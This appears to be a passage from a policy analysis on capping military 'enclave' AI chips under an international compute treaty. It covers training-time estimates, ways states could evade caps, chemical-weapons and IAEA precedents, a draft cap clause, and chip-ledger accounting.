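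If Scher and Thiergart's illustrative 30% penalty for splitting a run fell entirely on time, the two enclaves would need 3 days instead of 2.3 to reach 10^24, and 304 days instead of 234 to reach 10^26. Dividing the stock would therefore give the other parties less than one extra day at 10^24 and ten extra weeks at 10^26. The 30% is not a measurement, and Barnett notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing more efficient methods.

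Limiting the connections inside each enclave would do more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group but very slow links to everything outside. These slow links could carry the text that goes into and out of a finished model, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange during training. If the limit held, the 5,000 chips would form 39 separate groups. One group would need 91 days to reach 10^24 operations and 25 years to reach 10^26. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without seeing any code, but they would need physical access, which the host state created the enclave to avoid.

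Barnett also mentions that internet providers could check for the traffic patterns of distributed training, but accepts that a skilled adversary might evade this. A military would be especially well placed to do so because it could connect its enclaves over its own cables.

Allies create a bigger problem than multiple sites. Ten allied states that each had the running example's allowance would together hold 50,000 chips and could reach 10^26 in 23 days, or about 30 days with the 30% penalty. Yet each state would be within its own cap, and its stock alone would be too small for a quick breakout.

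The allies could split the training between enclaves without connecting them. The first could train a model for 23 days, perform 10^25 operations and send the unfinished model to the second on a drive. After ten such stages, the model would have passed 10^26 operations. This would still take 234 days, but no enclave would have performed more than a tenth of the work. If the treaty relied on signed totals of operations from each site, every total would look harmless. The parties could close this gap by attaching the count to the model, so that each new stage started from the operations already used. That rule is easy to write, but the inspecting side would struggle to trace the history of a model that moved between closed sites.

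Scher and Thiergart note that earlier work calls this kind of evasion "structured training", after similar practices in finance. Drafters could counter it with a joint cap for each alliance. Large alliances would object that each member has its own forces and secrets. States outside these alliances could object to separate caps with equally good reason, because every new member would raise an alliance's total.

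A state could also combine excluded chips with hidden ones. If the state in the running example had another 5,000 chips at undeclared sites, the time to reach 10^26 would fall from 234 days to 117. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a safety margin because several small violations can add up to a large one. For example, the limit for each category could be set at half the amount that would cause concern. Parties willing to tolerate at most 5,000 unchecked chips would then set the cap at 2,500.

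### Starting from a finished model

A state can bring an existing model into the enclave and continue training it there, so much of the computing will have happened elsewhere. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by about four months since January 2026. A state with a frontier developer on its territory may avoid even that delay, because the developer could supply its newest model.

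Further training can make an imported model dangerous in ways the original was not. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a generally capable model that cannot perform a particular dangerous task until someone fine-tunes it. This training may need only a modest amount of extra compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an informal Anthropic estimate that post-training improvements were adding the equivalent of a further threefold efficiency gain each year.

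The MIRI draft sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of older models, which the 5,000 chips would reach in 5.6 hours. If a treaty with a 10^26 threshold also set this ceiling at one-tenth of its threshold, the ceiling would be 10^25 FLOP, and the chips would reach it in 23 days. For a drafter worried about imported models, 23 days is therefore a more realistic estimate than 234 of how long the chips in the running example would take to reach a treaty limit.

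The alternative is to add the imported model's original training to the total. An enclave that imported a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP could then use only another 4 × 10^25 before it reached 10^26, which would take the 5,000 chips 94 days. This would treat a model the same way wherever it was trained. But developers often do not publish how much compute they used, so the parties would have to agree on estimates. The rule would also fail under a low threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, because many existing models are already above it and any further training of them would be illegal.

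### Running models without training them

Inference does not change a model's parameters, so it does not count towards a training threshold, no matter how many chips it uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft focuses on training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

The gap matters because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs can run on a few. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model with some room to spare. The enclave's 5,000 chips in the running example could therefore hold about 312 copies, and each copy can usually work on many requests at once.

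Barnett worries most about a model that can do AI research. Hundreds of copies working in an enclave could look for better algorithms without performing any operations that count toward the threshold. Any they found would shorten the times in the tables above, and the state could export them, since a new method is only information. Developers can also make some models more capable by letting them work on a problem for longer, which again uses inference and does not add to the training total.

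A fixed number of chips will also support more inference over time as software becomes more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by about five to ten times a year for frontier models. An enclave with a fixed stock of chips would benefit only from the part of that decline due to software, since the rest came from better hardware and economic forces.

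Research also needs experiments, which a cap would restrict more. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances which found that the most important ones needed large amounts of compute to develop and test, so researchers could not simply discover them on small models and scale them up. The article in Transformer similarly describes AI companies using a lot of compute on experiments before committing to a large run. A secret programme limited to 5,000 chips would have to divide them between the models proposing ideas and the experiments testing those ideas.

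Still, 5,000 chips allow a lot of experiments. They could finish a run of 10^22 FLOP every 34 minutes, or about 43 a day. The MIRI draft requires no approval for runs up to that size, although its limits on research would still apply. Under a treaty whose only limit was 10^26 FLOP, the chips could legally complete 15 runs of 10^25 FLOP in a year, each ten times the size at which the MIRI draft's ban begins.

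Unlike the training threshold, the cap on chips limits inference. Halving the running example's cap would halve the number of model copies the enclave could hold. How much protection this gives depends on what the best available model can do. Barnett would leave inference on existing models unrestricted because he judges that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, he thinks governments would have to monitor even small clusters, either by detecting forbidden kinds of work or by confirming that the chips ran only approved models. Inspectors could not do either at an enclave without learning something about the work inside it.

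## Writing a national cap: the chemical weapons precedent

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets armed forces keep a capped amount of what it otherwise forbids. Each member state may hold up to 1 tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve and blister agents, partly because its military needs small quantities to test gas masks and other protective equipment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the first model that a drafter of an AI cap would consider. States must declare the sites where they make the capped chemicals for military protection, and OPCW inspectors visit those sites routinely. The convention therefore shows that states will accept a cap on a military activity when others can check it, but it offers much less support for a cap on computing that nobody inspects.

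### What a state may make and keep

The convention lists these chemicals in its Schedule 1. *Annexure on Chemicals*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), reproduces the criteria for listing. States consider, among other things, whether a chemical is toxic enough to serve as a weapon and whether it has "little or no use" for permitted purposes.

The limits are in Part VI of the convention's Verification Annex, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces them in *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, in amounts it can justify for those purposes. It may never hold more than 1 tonne in total or acquire more than 1 tonne in any year, whether it makes the chemicals, takes them from old weapons stocks or receives them from another country. Without the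 yearly limit, a state could repeatedly use up its tonne and replace it.

Most production must take place at one site, the "single small-scale facility". Each reaction vessel there may hold at most 100 litres, and those larger than 5 litres may hold at most 500 litres in total. The state may not set up the production lines to run continuously. These rules limit how fast the site could produce weapons if the government broke the treaty, because it would first have to install bigger equipment.

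The state may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other facility. Further facilities may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for those civilian purposes do not have to declare anything or admit inspectors. This is the only exemption from declaration and inspection in Part VI, and it does not cover protective work, so a military programme must declare even its smallest production. The convention is therefore stricter with military programmes than with civilian research, whereas an AI treaty with a military exclusion would be stricter with civilians.

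### Declarations and inspections

At least 180 days before a new small-scale facility opens, the state must give the OPCW the facility's precise location and a technical description, with diagrams and an equipment inventory. The state must also agree with the OPCW on detailed inspection procedures before the facility starts work.

Each year, the state submits its production plans at least 90 days before the year begins. Within 90 days after the year ends, it reports what the facility made, used, received and shipped, and how much the facility held at the end of the year. The state must also report the largest amount held at any time during the year, so it cannot legally exceed the cap for months and then empty the store in December.

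Inspectors first check the equipment, including the size of the vessels. On later visits they check that the state has declared its quantities correctly and stayed within 1 tonne. Part VI also provides for monitoring instruments on site.

Twenty-four states had a total of 28 Schedule 1 facilities at the end of 2024, and all of them were open to inspection (OPCW, 2025). Schedule 2 covers less dangerous chemicals, and only 229 of its 457 declared plants were open to inspection. During 2024, inspectors visited 11 of the Schedule 1 facilities and spent about 21 inspector-days on each. They visited only 3% of the ordinary chemical plants they were entitled to inspect.

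The states that accept these terms include military rivals. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that declared planned Schedule 1 activity for 2026, including the United States, China, India and Pakistan.

Britain's small-scale facility is at Porton Down, a defence laboratory. OPCW inspectors visited it in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The department counts 23 Schedule 1 inspections in Britain since 1997, and in recent years they have taken place every second year. A secretive military site can evidently accept routine inspections when both sides have agreed in advance what the inspectors will check. But measuring a stock of chemicals probably reveals less than examining a classified server would.

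States can also declare a site to inspectors without making it public. One of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons asked the OPCW to keep its name confidential, and the organisation still calls it "a State Party" in public reports. An AI treaty could keep the declared locations of enclaves confidential in the same way.

The British schedule would be far too slow for AI chips. In two years, the 5,000 chips in the running example could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the higher training threshold. An AI treaty would need instruments that work between visits, and it could not rely on every visit taking place. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, but only 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. The number had recovered to 200 by 2024, and in its *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*, the UK government welcomed a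 budget that would restore it to 241 in 2027. But members then paid late, leaving the OPCW short of money. *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the Director-General as saying the shortfall was about a quarter of the 2026 budget. She asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December. If an AI inspectorate paused for a few months, a state could complete a large part of a forbidden training run before the inspectors returned.

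### What declarations can miss

A cap covers only what a state declares or what others can find. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents that the government had declared. Yet the organisation could never confirm that the declaration was complete, as OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) explains. Syria amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities with six more warfare agents. After Assad fell, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

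Russia is not on the list of states with planned Schedule 1 activity for 2026. This alone proves nothing, because a state that makes none of these chemicals has nothing to declare. But Britain accuses Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018 and another against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, and repeated the charge in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. If Britain is right, regular visits to declared laboratories did not prevent the attacks. The convention allows states to request challenge inspections to look for hidden stocks, but no state has ever requested one.

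Routine visits are still useful when a state is honest. In 108 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Some of these gaps were presumably mistakes that nobody would have noticed from the paperwork alone. An enclave's declarations would contain similar errors, and the inspecting side would have fewer chances to correct them.

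### How dangerous one tonne is

The permitted stock of 1 tonne is tiny beside a military arsenal. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, and Syria alone declared 1,300 tonnes of agents. The convention also excludes plants that can make less than 1 tonne from its definition of a chemical weapons production facility, according to the text reproduced by NACWC. This suggests that the negotiators thought smaller quantities would not matter in a war.

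A tonne could still kill many people. The 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people with at least ten rockets, according to an Arabic report by Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) on the OPCW's work in Syria. A tonne of nerve agent divided among ten rockets would be 100 kilograms per rocket. A state could therefore probably carry out a massacre with its legal allowance, though it could not supply an army for long. The parties accepted that risk so that they could test protective equipment and do medical research.

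By this standard, the cap in the running example is generous. It is between a twentieth and a half of the number of chips that Barnett expects a frontier model to need. If the cap were the same fraction of his higher figure, 100,000 chips, as 1 tonne was of Syria's stock, it would be 77 chips. Those chips would take about five months to reach 10^24 FLOP and 42 years to reach 10^26. An intelligence agency would find 77 chips hard to work with, but a drafter who proposes thousands cannot cite the chemical precedent in support.

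### The same limits for AI chips

Each limit in Part VI has a rough equivalent for excluded compute. The figures in the last column are illustrative and assume a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Limit in Part VI | Equivalent for AI chips | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne held at any time | National total | 5,000 H100-equivalents |
| One small-scale facility and one smaller protective facility | Number of enclaves | Two |
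| 500 litres for all larger vessels | Limit per enclave | 3,000 H100-equivalents |
| 100 litres per vessel, no continuous production | Limit on connections | 10 megabits a second leaving each enclave |
| 1 tonne acquired in a year | Yearly limit on operations | 5 × 10^25 FLOP in any 365 days |

The national total is the simplest part to carry over to an AI treaty, but a government has to know its total before declaring it. Britain requires a licence from anyone who makes, holds or uses Schedule 1 chemicals, with some exemptions, partly to keep the country under its one-tonne limit. It issued 11 individual licences in 2025. An AI treaty would require one office in each state to know about every excluded chip, including those held by the state's rival intelligence agencies. Some agencies would resist sharing this information even within their own government.

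Having few enclaves gives the inspecting side fewer fences to watch. Part VI limits the second protective facility to 10 kilograms, or 1% of a tonne. The same proportion would leave the second enclave with 50 chips, too few to replace the first if an enemy destroyed it. The running example therefore allows up to 3,000 chips at either site. An enclave with 3,000 chips would need 390 days to reach 10^26 FLOP on its own.

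That limit does little if the two enclaves can train a model together. The MIRI draft's networking threshold of 25 gigabits a second is reasonable for chips in neighbouring halls but much too high for two enclaves. A link of that speed could carry a one-terabyte model in about five minutes, and some distributed training methods combine their copies of a model far less often than that. At 10 megabits a second, the same transfer would take about nine days.

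Ten megabits a second is enough to send many written reports, but not much video. The limit could apply only to data leaving an enclave. Satellite images and other intelligence could then enter quickly, while any enclave taking part in distributed training would have to send its results out slowly. The state could still compress the data or carry it out on a drive, so the limit would make distributed training slower and more awkward but would not rule it out.

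The yearly limit on operations does the most to slow a forbidden run. A limit of 5 × 10^25 would let the 5,000 chips do about a third of the operations they could do running nonstop for a year, which might be enough for analysts whose demand varies during the day. Even if the state used the whole allowance on one model, it would get only halfway to the higher threshold in a year.

If the limit applied to calendar years, the state could run its chips at full speed for the last 117 days of one year and the first 117 days of the next, reaching 10^26 FLOP in 234 days, the same as with no limit. If the limit applies to any period of 365 days, the state has to wait after the first 117 days, and the run takes at least 482 days.

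None of this would work with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, because the 5,000 chips pass it in 2.3 days. A yearly limit low enough to prevent a violation would leave the chips idle for the other 363 days of the year.

### Where the comparison fails

Testing a mask uses up the chemical, but a chip can be reused, possibly for years. A limit on a stock of nerve agent therefore limits the total harm it can do, while a limit on chips restricts only how much work they can do in a given time. The yearly limit on operations therefore matters more for computing than the yearly limit on acquisitions does for chemicals.

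A trained model also differs from a chemical weapon in that it can be copied. A state that secretly trains a model can copy it to every computer it owns, including computers in the inspected inventory, whereas a state that secretly makes a tonne of nerve agent has only that tonne.

A tonne of a given nerve agent is also as poisonous today as it was in 1997, when the convention came into force, whereas a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Counting in H100-equivalents solves part of this problem, since a state whose chips are five times as fast as an H100 may keep only 1,000 of them. But the unit measures peak speed, so it would miss better algorithms and any chip design that got more useful work from the same number of operations.

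Chemical inspectors can investigate a plant's past activity by taking samples and analysing them for undeclared chemicals, as they did in six industry inspections in 2024. Computing inspectors have no equivalent method, because a training run leaves no residue on a chip. Once the operator has deleted the files and logs, an inspector who examines the hardware may be unable to tell a year of translation work from a year of forbidden training.

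A cap on AI chips would also be harder to agree on politically. Governments gave up very little when they capped chemicals that have almost no peaceful use and that few armies still wanted. Between 1997 and 2023, states took only 2.9 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals out of their weapons stocks for permitted purposes. This figure excludes new production, but it suggests that the cap seldom constrained anyone. AI chips are useful for nearly everything an intelligence agency does, and demand for them is growing. A military would probably fill an allowance of 5,000 chips immediately and ask for more.

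### A cap clause for the running example

A clause for a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP might read as follows. No government has proposed this text.

1. A state may hold excluded compute of up to 5,000 H100-equivalents, with up to 400,000 gigabytes of accelerator memory. One H100-equivalent is 15,824 units of total processing performance. Idle, spare and broken chips count in full.
2. The state may keep these chips at no more than two enclaves, with no more than 3,000 H100-equivalents at either.
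3. The state may not connect the enclaves to each other. Neither enclave may send out more than 10 megabits of data a second.
4. In any period of 365 days, the excluded chips may perform no more than 5 × 10^25 operations, for training and all other work combined.
5. The ban on training above 10^26 FLOP applies inside an enclave. The count for each model includes all the training it received before it arrived.
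6. At least 180 days before it opens an enclave, the state shall declare the location, boundary and maximum capacity to the inspecting side. Within 90 days after each year ends, it shall declare the largest number of H100-equivalents that each enclave held on any day, the number at the end of the year and the total operations performed.
7. The state may not open an enclave until it has agreed with the inspecting side, in writing, how the inspecting side will check these figures.
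8. On each anniversary of the treaty's entry into force, the limits on chips, memory and operations fall by half, unless all parties agree on different figures. The state shall move any surplus chips into the inspected inventory within 90 days. The exclusion ends after five years unless all parties renew it.

Paragraph 1 counts broken chips because the inspecting side could not tell from outside whether a chip worked. It counts spares because a state could otherwise call half its stock spare and switch it on later. The paragraph also defines the unit by a number instead of a product, so the cap would keep its meaning after NVIDIA stopped selling the H100.

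Paragraph 7 copies the convention's rule that a state must agree on inspection procedures before a new small-scale facility starts work. The rule matters more here because the inspecting side has no routine access to enclaves. If the two sides cannot agree on how to check an enclave, its chips stay in the inspected inventory, which gives the state that wants secrecy a reason to keep negotiating. The written agreement could combine outside monitoring with limited visits to count chips, and its terms could differ between enclaves.

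Paragraph 4 would be the hardest to check. An inspector can count chips during a short visit, but the total number of operations accumulates over the year, and the host state's own figure would be unverified. Until the parties have a meter they both trust, they might have to estimate the total from electricity use and treat the limit as approximate.

The clause gives each state its own allowance. An alliance that accepted a joint cap would need a separate paragraph to divide it among the members.

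### Lowering the number

The 1-tonne limit has not changed since 1997 and has not needed to. The list of chemicals did need to change, but the parties did not amend it until 2019, 22 years later. They then added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). An AI cap left unrevised for 22 years would be useless long before the 22 years were up.

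The convention's way of handling new chemicals is still worth copying. OPCW (2020), a note on the 2019 amendments, explains that once a change to the list takes effect, the existing duties in Part VI apply to the added chemicals. States did not have to negotiate new declarations. An AI treaty could put its formula for converting chips into H100-equivalents in a technical annex. When a new type of processor appeared, the parties would need to agree only on how to count it, and the existing cap, declarations and checks would then apply to it.

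Paragraph 8 lowers the cap automatically and requires consent to stop a cut, so the cap still falls when the parties disagree. If lowering it required everyone's consent instead, the state with the most to lose would refuse, and the cap would stay at 5,000 while algorithms improved.

Halving each year is a compromise that would not keep up with the previous section's estimates of algorithmic progress. After two years the cap would be 1,250 chips. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, those chips would take 104 days to train a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start, compared with 26 days if the cap had not been cut. At a sixfold rate, they would take 26 days instead of 6.5. The yearly limit on operations would also weaken. By the start of the third year it would be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP needed to train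 such a model at the threefold rate.

Cutting the cap by two-thirds a year would match the threefold estimate, but it would leave the military with about 560 chips after two years. The military might tolerate halving the cap each year, because better software would help it too. If its work became three times as efficient each year, 2,500 chips could do after one year what 7,500 could do at the start. It could also keep using the chips above the cap, although inspectors could now examine them.

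Yearly cuts would be too slow if a new method suddenly reduced the compute needed by a factor of seven or more. The clause could let any party call a review within 30 days of such a discovery and freeze new deliveries to enclaves until the review ended. A state that made the discovery in secret would have no reason to call a review.

Governments will also ask for a way to raise the cap in wartime. Paragraph 8 permits an increase only if every party agrees, and a state at war with another party would be unlikely to get that consent. Militaries would more readily accept a rule that allowed temporary increases without consent, but it would let a state enlarge its enclaves when the other parties had most reason to fear a breakout.

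## Accounting for chips that move into and out of the excluded stock

A cap of 5,000 H100-equivalents restrains a state only if other governments can tell how much it holds. Inspectors cannot count the chips inside an enclave whenever they like. But they can watch chips arrive and leave, because every chip comes from a factory or another data centre and, unless someone destroys it, eventually goes somewhere else. A ledger uses those movements to calculate what is inside:

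closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − returns − verified destruction

An arrival is a chip that enters an enclave from the inspected inventory or from a monitored factory. A return is a chip that goes back to the inspected inventory. Verified destruction means that inspectors have confirmed nobody can use the chip again. The ledger lists every chip by serial number and by its value in H100-equivalents, the unit the cap uses.

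Article V of the MIRI draft already contains most of what such a ledger needs, although Scher and colleagues wrote it for chips that stay open to inspectors. Each state would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the clusters' locations, chip types, quantities and connections, and serial numbers "where available". A 90-day interval is too long for an enclave, because in that time the 5,000 chips in the running example could do 38% of the work needed to reach 10^26 FLOP. The state should instead record each movement on the day it happens. A chip without a serial number should not enter an enclave until inspectors have tagged it.

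*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts the methods of nuclear inspectors to computer chips. In its scheme, every advanced AI chip has a unique identifier, and a state may keep its data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit for a limited time. Baker uses the scheme to show that reliable chip accounts could be based mainly on methods that have worked for nuclear treaties, and does not recommend it as a policy. Baker also notes that a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one, which would apply to a false list of 5,000 serial numbers.

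### Moving 320 chips into an enclave

Suppose the state in the running example holds 4,600 H100s, with 2,600 at its first enclave and 2,000 at its second. It wants to move another 320, in 40 servers of eight chips each, from a commercial data centre to the first enclave.

The state first gives notice of the transfer. The MIRI draft requires at least 14 days' notice, and its technical body must approve every transfer. Since the United States and China can each veto that body's decisions, either could hold up the other's military hardware for any reason. For an enclave, a drafter could let the inspecting side refuse only if the serial numbers do not match chips in the inspected inventory or the delivery would exceed a limit. This delivery would bring the first enclave to 2,920 H100-equivalents and the national total to 4,920. Both are within the limits, so the inspecting side would have to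 agree.

Inspectors then visit the commercial data centre and compare the chips' serial numbers with those in the notice. They should also test how fast some of the chips run, because the state could gain by passing off a stronger chip as an H100. Such a test is easiest at this point because the chips have not yet held any military data.

Once the inspectors are satisfied, they watch the host's staff load the servers into containers and close them with seals that show tampering, similar to those the IAEA uses on stored nuclear material. If a seal is intact, inspectors can assume that the contents have not changed since they last looked. They accompany the shipment to the enclave, and Baker suggests video cameras and satellite tracking for the vehicles. At the gate, the inspectors check the seals and remove the trackers, and the host takes the containers inside. On the same day, the state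 adds 320 to the excluded ledger and subtracts the same number from the register of the inspected inventory. If only one figure changes, the inspecting side knows that something is wrong.

This procedure also exposes the host state to a risk of sabotage, because a rival learns two weeks ahead exactly which servers will do the host's secret work, and the rival's inspectors have stood next to them. The host could reduce this risk by keeping its own guards on the servers throughout and handling the equipment itself. It could also give notice of 400 chips, let inspectors check them all, and choose at the last moment which 320 to send.

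A return follows the same steps in the other direction, but the state now has a different reason to cheat. Each chip it returns makes room for another under the cap, so it might hand over broken boards or dummies and keep the working processors. Inspectors would need to switch on and test the returned chips before crediting them to the ledger. They would also check each serial number against the list of chips that went in, because a chip that comes out of an enclave without having entered it must have come from an undeclared stock.

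### Finding transfers that the state does not report

A state could also move chips from the inspected inventory into an enclave without telling anyone. The ledger would not record the arrival, but the chips would be missing from the data centre they came from. Baker's answer is for inspectors to pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask the operator to produce those chips. The number of chips they need to check is:

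chips to check = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips on the register, M is the number missing and p is the chance of finding at least one gap. Suppose the inspected inventory is 1 million chips and the inspectors want a 90% chance of detection. The inspectors need to check about 460 chips if the state has secretly moved 5,000, and about 2,300 if it has moved 1,000. These figures are for one round of inspections, so quarterly rounds would need four times as many checks a year.

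Even the larger figure is well under 1% of the inventory, so unreported transfers on this scale would be risky for the state. But the method lets an operator explain a missing chip by saying that it left yesterday. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrives. If every transfer also requires 14 days' notice, loss or theft is the only innocent explanation for a chip that is neither in its rack nor on a notified shipment.

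Sampling will not catch a small number of missing chips. Finding 80 missing from 1 million, with the same 90% chance, would take nearly 29,000 checks. But adding 80 chips to a forbidden run on 5,000 would shorten it by less than 2%, which the parties can tolerate.

### Submarine fuel under nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards already include a procedure for taking sensitive material out of inspection for military use. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA verify their nuclear material. Their agreements with the agency are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972).

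The NPT requires inspections only of "peaceful nuclear activities", and it bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy. A country without nuclear weapons may therefore build a nuclear-powered submarine, and paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets out how it can withdraw the fuel from inspection.

The state first tells the agency what the military activity is. It must make clear that it has not promised to use the material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use it for nuclear weapons during the withdrawal. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the withdrawal. Under the IAEA text, the state must keep the agency informed of the "total quantity and composition" of the material outside safeguards and of any exports. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.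 The agency's consent covers only matters such as timing, procedures and reporting, not the military activity itself, and the agency receives no classified knowledge of that activity.

Negotiators considered giving other countries more control. According to Mayhew (2023), *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA's Director General proposed that each arrangement should need approval from the agency's Board of Governors, on which member states sit. The drafting committee rejected the idea. Its members argued that the NPT did not prohibit these uses, so the agency should agree quickly and no country should be able to block an arrangement because it disliked the purpose. The Director General may consult the Board but does not have to.

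Critics can object that paragraph 14 lets a state remove uranium of any enrichment from inspection, including uranium suitable for a bomb. The agency learns how much was removed but cannot check where it is, so a state could use a submarine programme as cover for a weapons programme. Defenders can reply, as the drafting committee did, that the agency should not obstruct what the treaty allows. They can add that the paragraph at least requires the state to report the quantity and return the material to inspection afterwards.

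Nobody had tested either argument in practice when Mayhew wrote in May 2023, because no state had ever made a paragraph 14 arrangement. Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, had opened talks with the agency by then. Their arrangements could differ considerably, since Australia planned to receive its fuel from abroad inside sealed reactors and Brazil planned to make its own. Mayhew expects the terms to depend on factors such as the enrichment of the fuel, the state's access to it and the length of the withdrawal. He points out that the first arrangement will set a precedent for later ones. Some people have suggested a standard formula, and Mayhew wants any such formula to come from a technical process, not a political one.

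A drafter of an AI treaty can borrow several things from paragraph 14. The limit on the agency's consent is the model for the two grounds of refusal suggested above, the automatic return to inspection suits chips well, and reporting the total quantity is the minimum that a ledger needs. But the paragraph doesn't limit how much a state may withdraw, so on its own it would be a poor model for a capped exclusion. It also deals with a slower threat, because a state that wanted to make a bomb from submarine fuel would have to remove the fuel from the reactor and process it, whereas a state with an enclave full of chips only has to run a different program. And no state had used the procedure in half a century, so it shows only that governments will accept such a clause on paper, which is weaker evidence than the inspection record of the chemical weapons laboratories.

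### Replacing old chips with stronger ones

AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, so the state will want to replace the ones in its enclaves. Suppose that after the delivery of 320 chips, it replaces 1,000 H100s at the first enclave with 1,000 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100-equivalents.

| Entry in the ledger | Chips held | H100-equivalents held | Room under the cap |
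|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4,600 | 4,600 | 400 |
| 320 H100s arrive | 4,920 | 4,920 | 80 |
| 1,000 H100s leave | 3,920 | 3,920 | 1,080 |
| 1,000 newer chips arrive | 4,920 | 6,420 | −1,420 |

After the replacement, the state exceeds its cap by 1,420 H100-equivalents, and the time it would need to reach 10^26 FLOP has fallen from 238 days to 182. But an inspector who counted the chips inside the enclave would find 4,920 both before and after, and might conclude that nothing had changed.

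The inspecting side would see the problem in the ledger before the new chips arrived. From the chip type in the state's notice, it would calculate that the 1,000 chips were worth 2,500 H100-equivalents, when there was room for only 1,080. It could approve 432 of them. To install all 1,000, the state would first have to give up many more of its old chips.

The order of replacement also matters, because the cap applies at every moment. An operator would normally want to install and test the new machines before removing the old ones, but if all the new chips arrived before any old ones left, the enclaves would briefly hold 7,420 H100-equivalents. The state would have to replace its chips in small batches and accept some loss of capacity during the process. A treaty could allow a short overlap if the old chips were already in sealed containers at the gate.

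Memory may be a tighter limit than speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 4,920 of them have 393,600 gigabytes, which is 6,400 below the limit in the cap clause. If the state replaced 1,000 H100s one for one with chips that had more than 86.4 gigabytes each, it would exceed the memory limit even if the new chips were no faster.

INFCIRC/153 deals with a similar problem in uranium. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium from safeguards, but the agency adjusts the uranium's weight for its enrichment. It multiplies the weight by the enrichment if that is 20% or more, and by five times the square of the enrichment if it is lower. Ten kilograms at 10% therefore count as 0.5 kilograms, within the limit, but 10 kilograms at 20% count as 2 kilograms and exceed it. As with the chips, a state can exceed the limit by exchanging one item for another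 of the same size.

### Chips that cannot come back

The ledger assumes that a chip can leave an enclave, but a security agency may refuse to release one that has processed classified data. An AI chip's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but other components in a server keep data, and an agency may not trust its own staff to find and remove them all.

The MIRI draft counts broken or unwanted chips as working chips until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy them without oversight or salvage parts from them without permission. The same rule would suit an enclave. To stop counting a chip that it will not return, the state would have to destroy the chip in front of inspectors.

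The host could destroy the chips in a room at the edge of the enclave. Inspectors would read the serial numbers, watch a machine crush the chips and issue a certificate, without seeing where the chips had been or touching anything that might hold data. The weak point is that the host could substitute dummies with copied serial numbers before the crushing. Inspectors would want to test a random sample of the chips first, but a cautious security agency might forbid this. The two sides could then agree to examine the chips without switching them on, such as by weighing them or opening a few to look at the silicon.

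Baker also mentions storing old chips until they are obsolete before destroying them, so that a state would gain little by faking their destruction. This works less well under a fixed training threshold, because a ten-year-old H100 would still perform as many operations per second as a new one. The chips would have to stay on the ledger while in storage.

When the cap clause halves the limit after a year, a state with 4,920 H100s would have to return 2,420 of them. If its security agency refuses to release them, the clause should let the state destroy them under verification instead. Otherwise the state would have to either break the cap or release chips it considers secret. Destruction could become expensive, since 2,420 H100s cost about $76 million new at the MIRI draft's 2025 prices.

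### Rented chips

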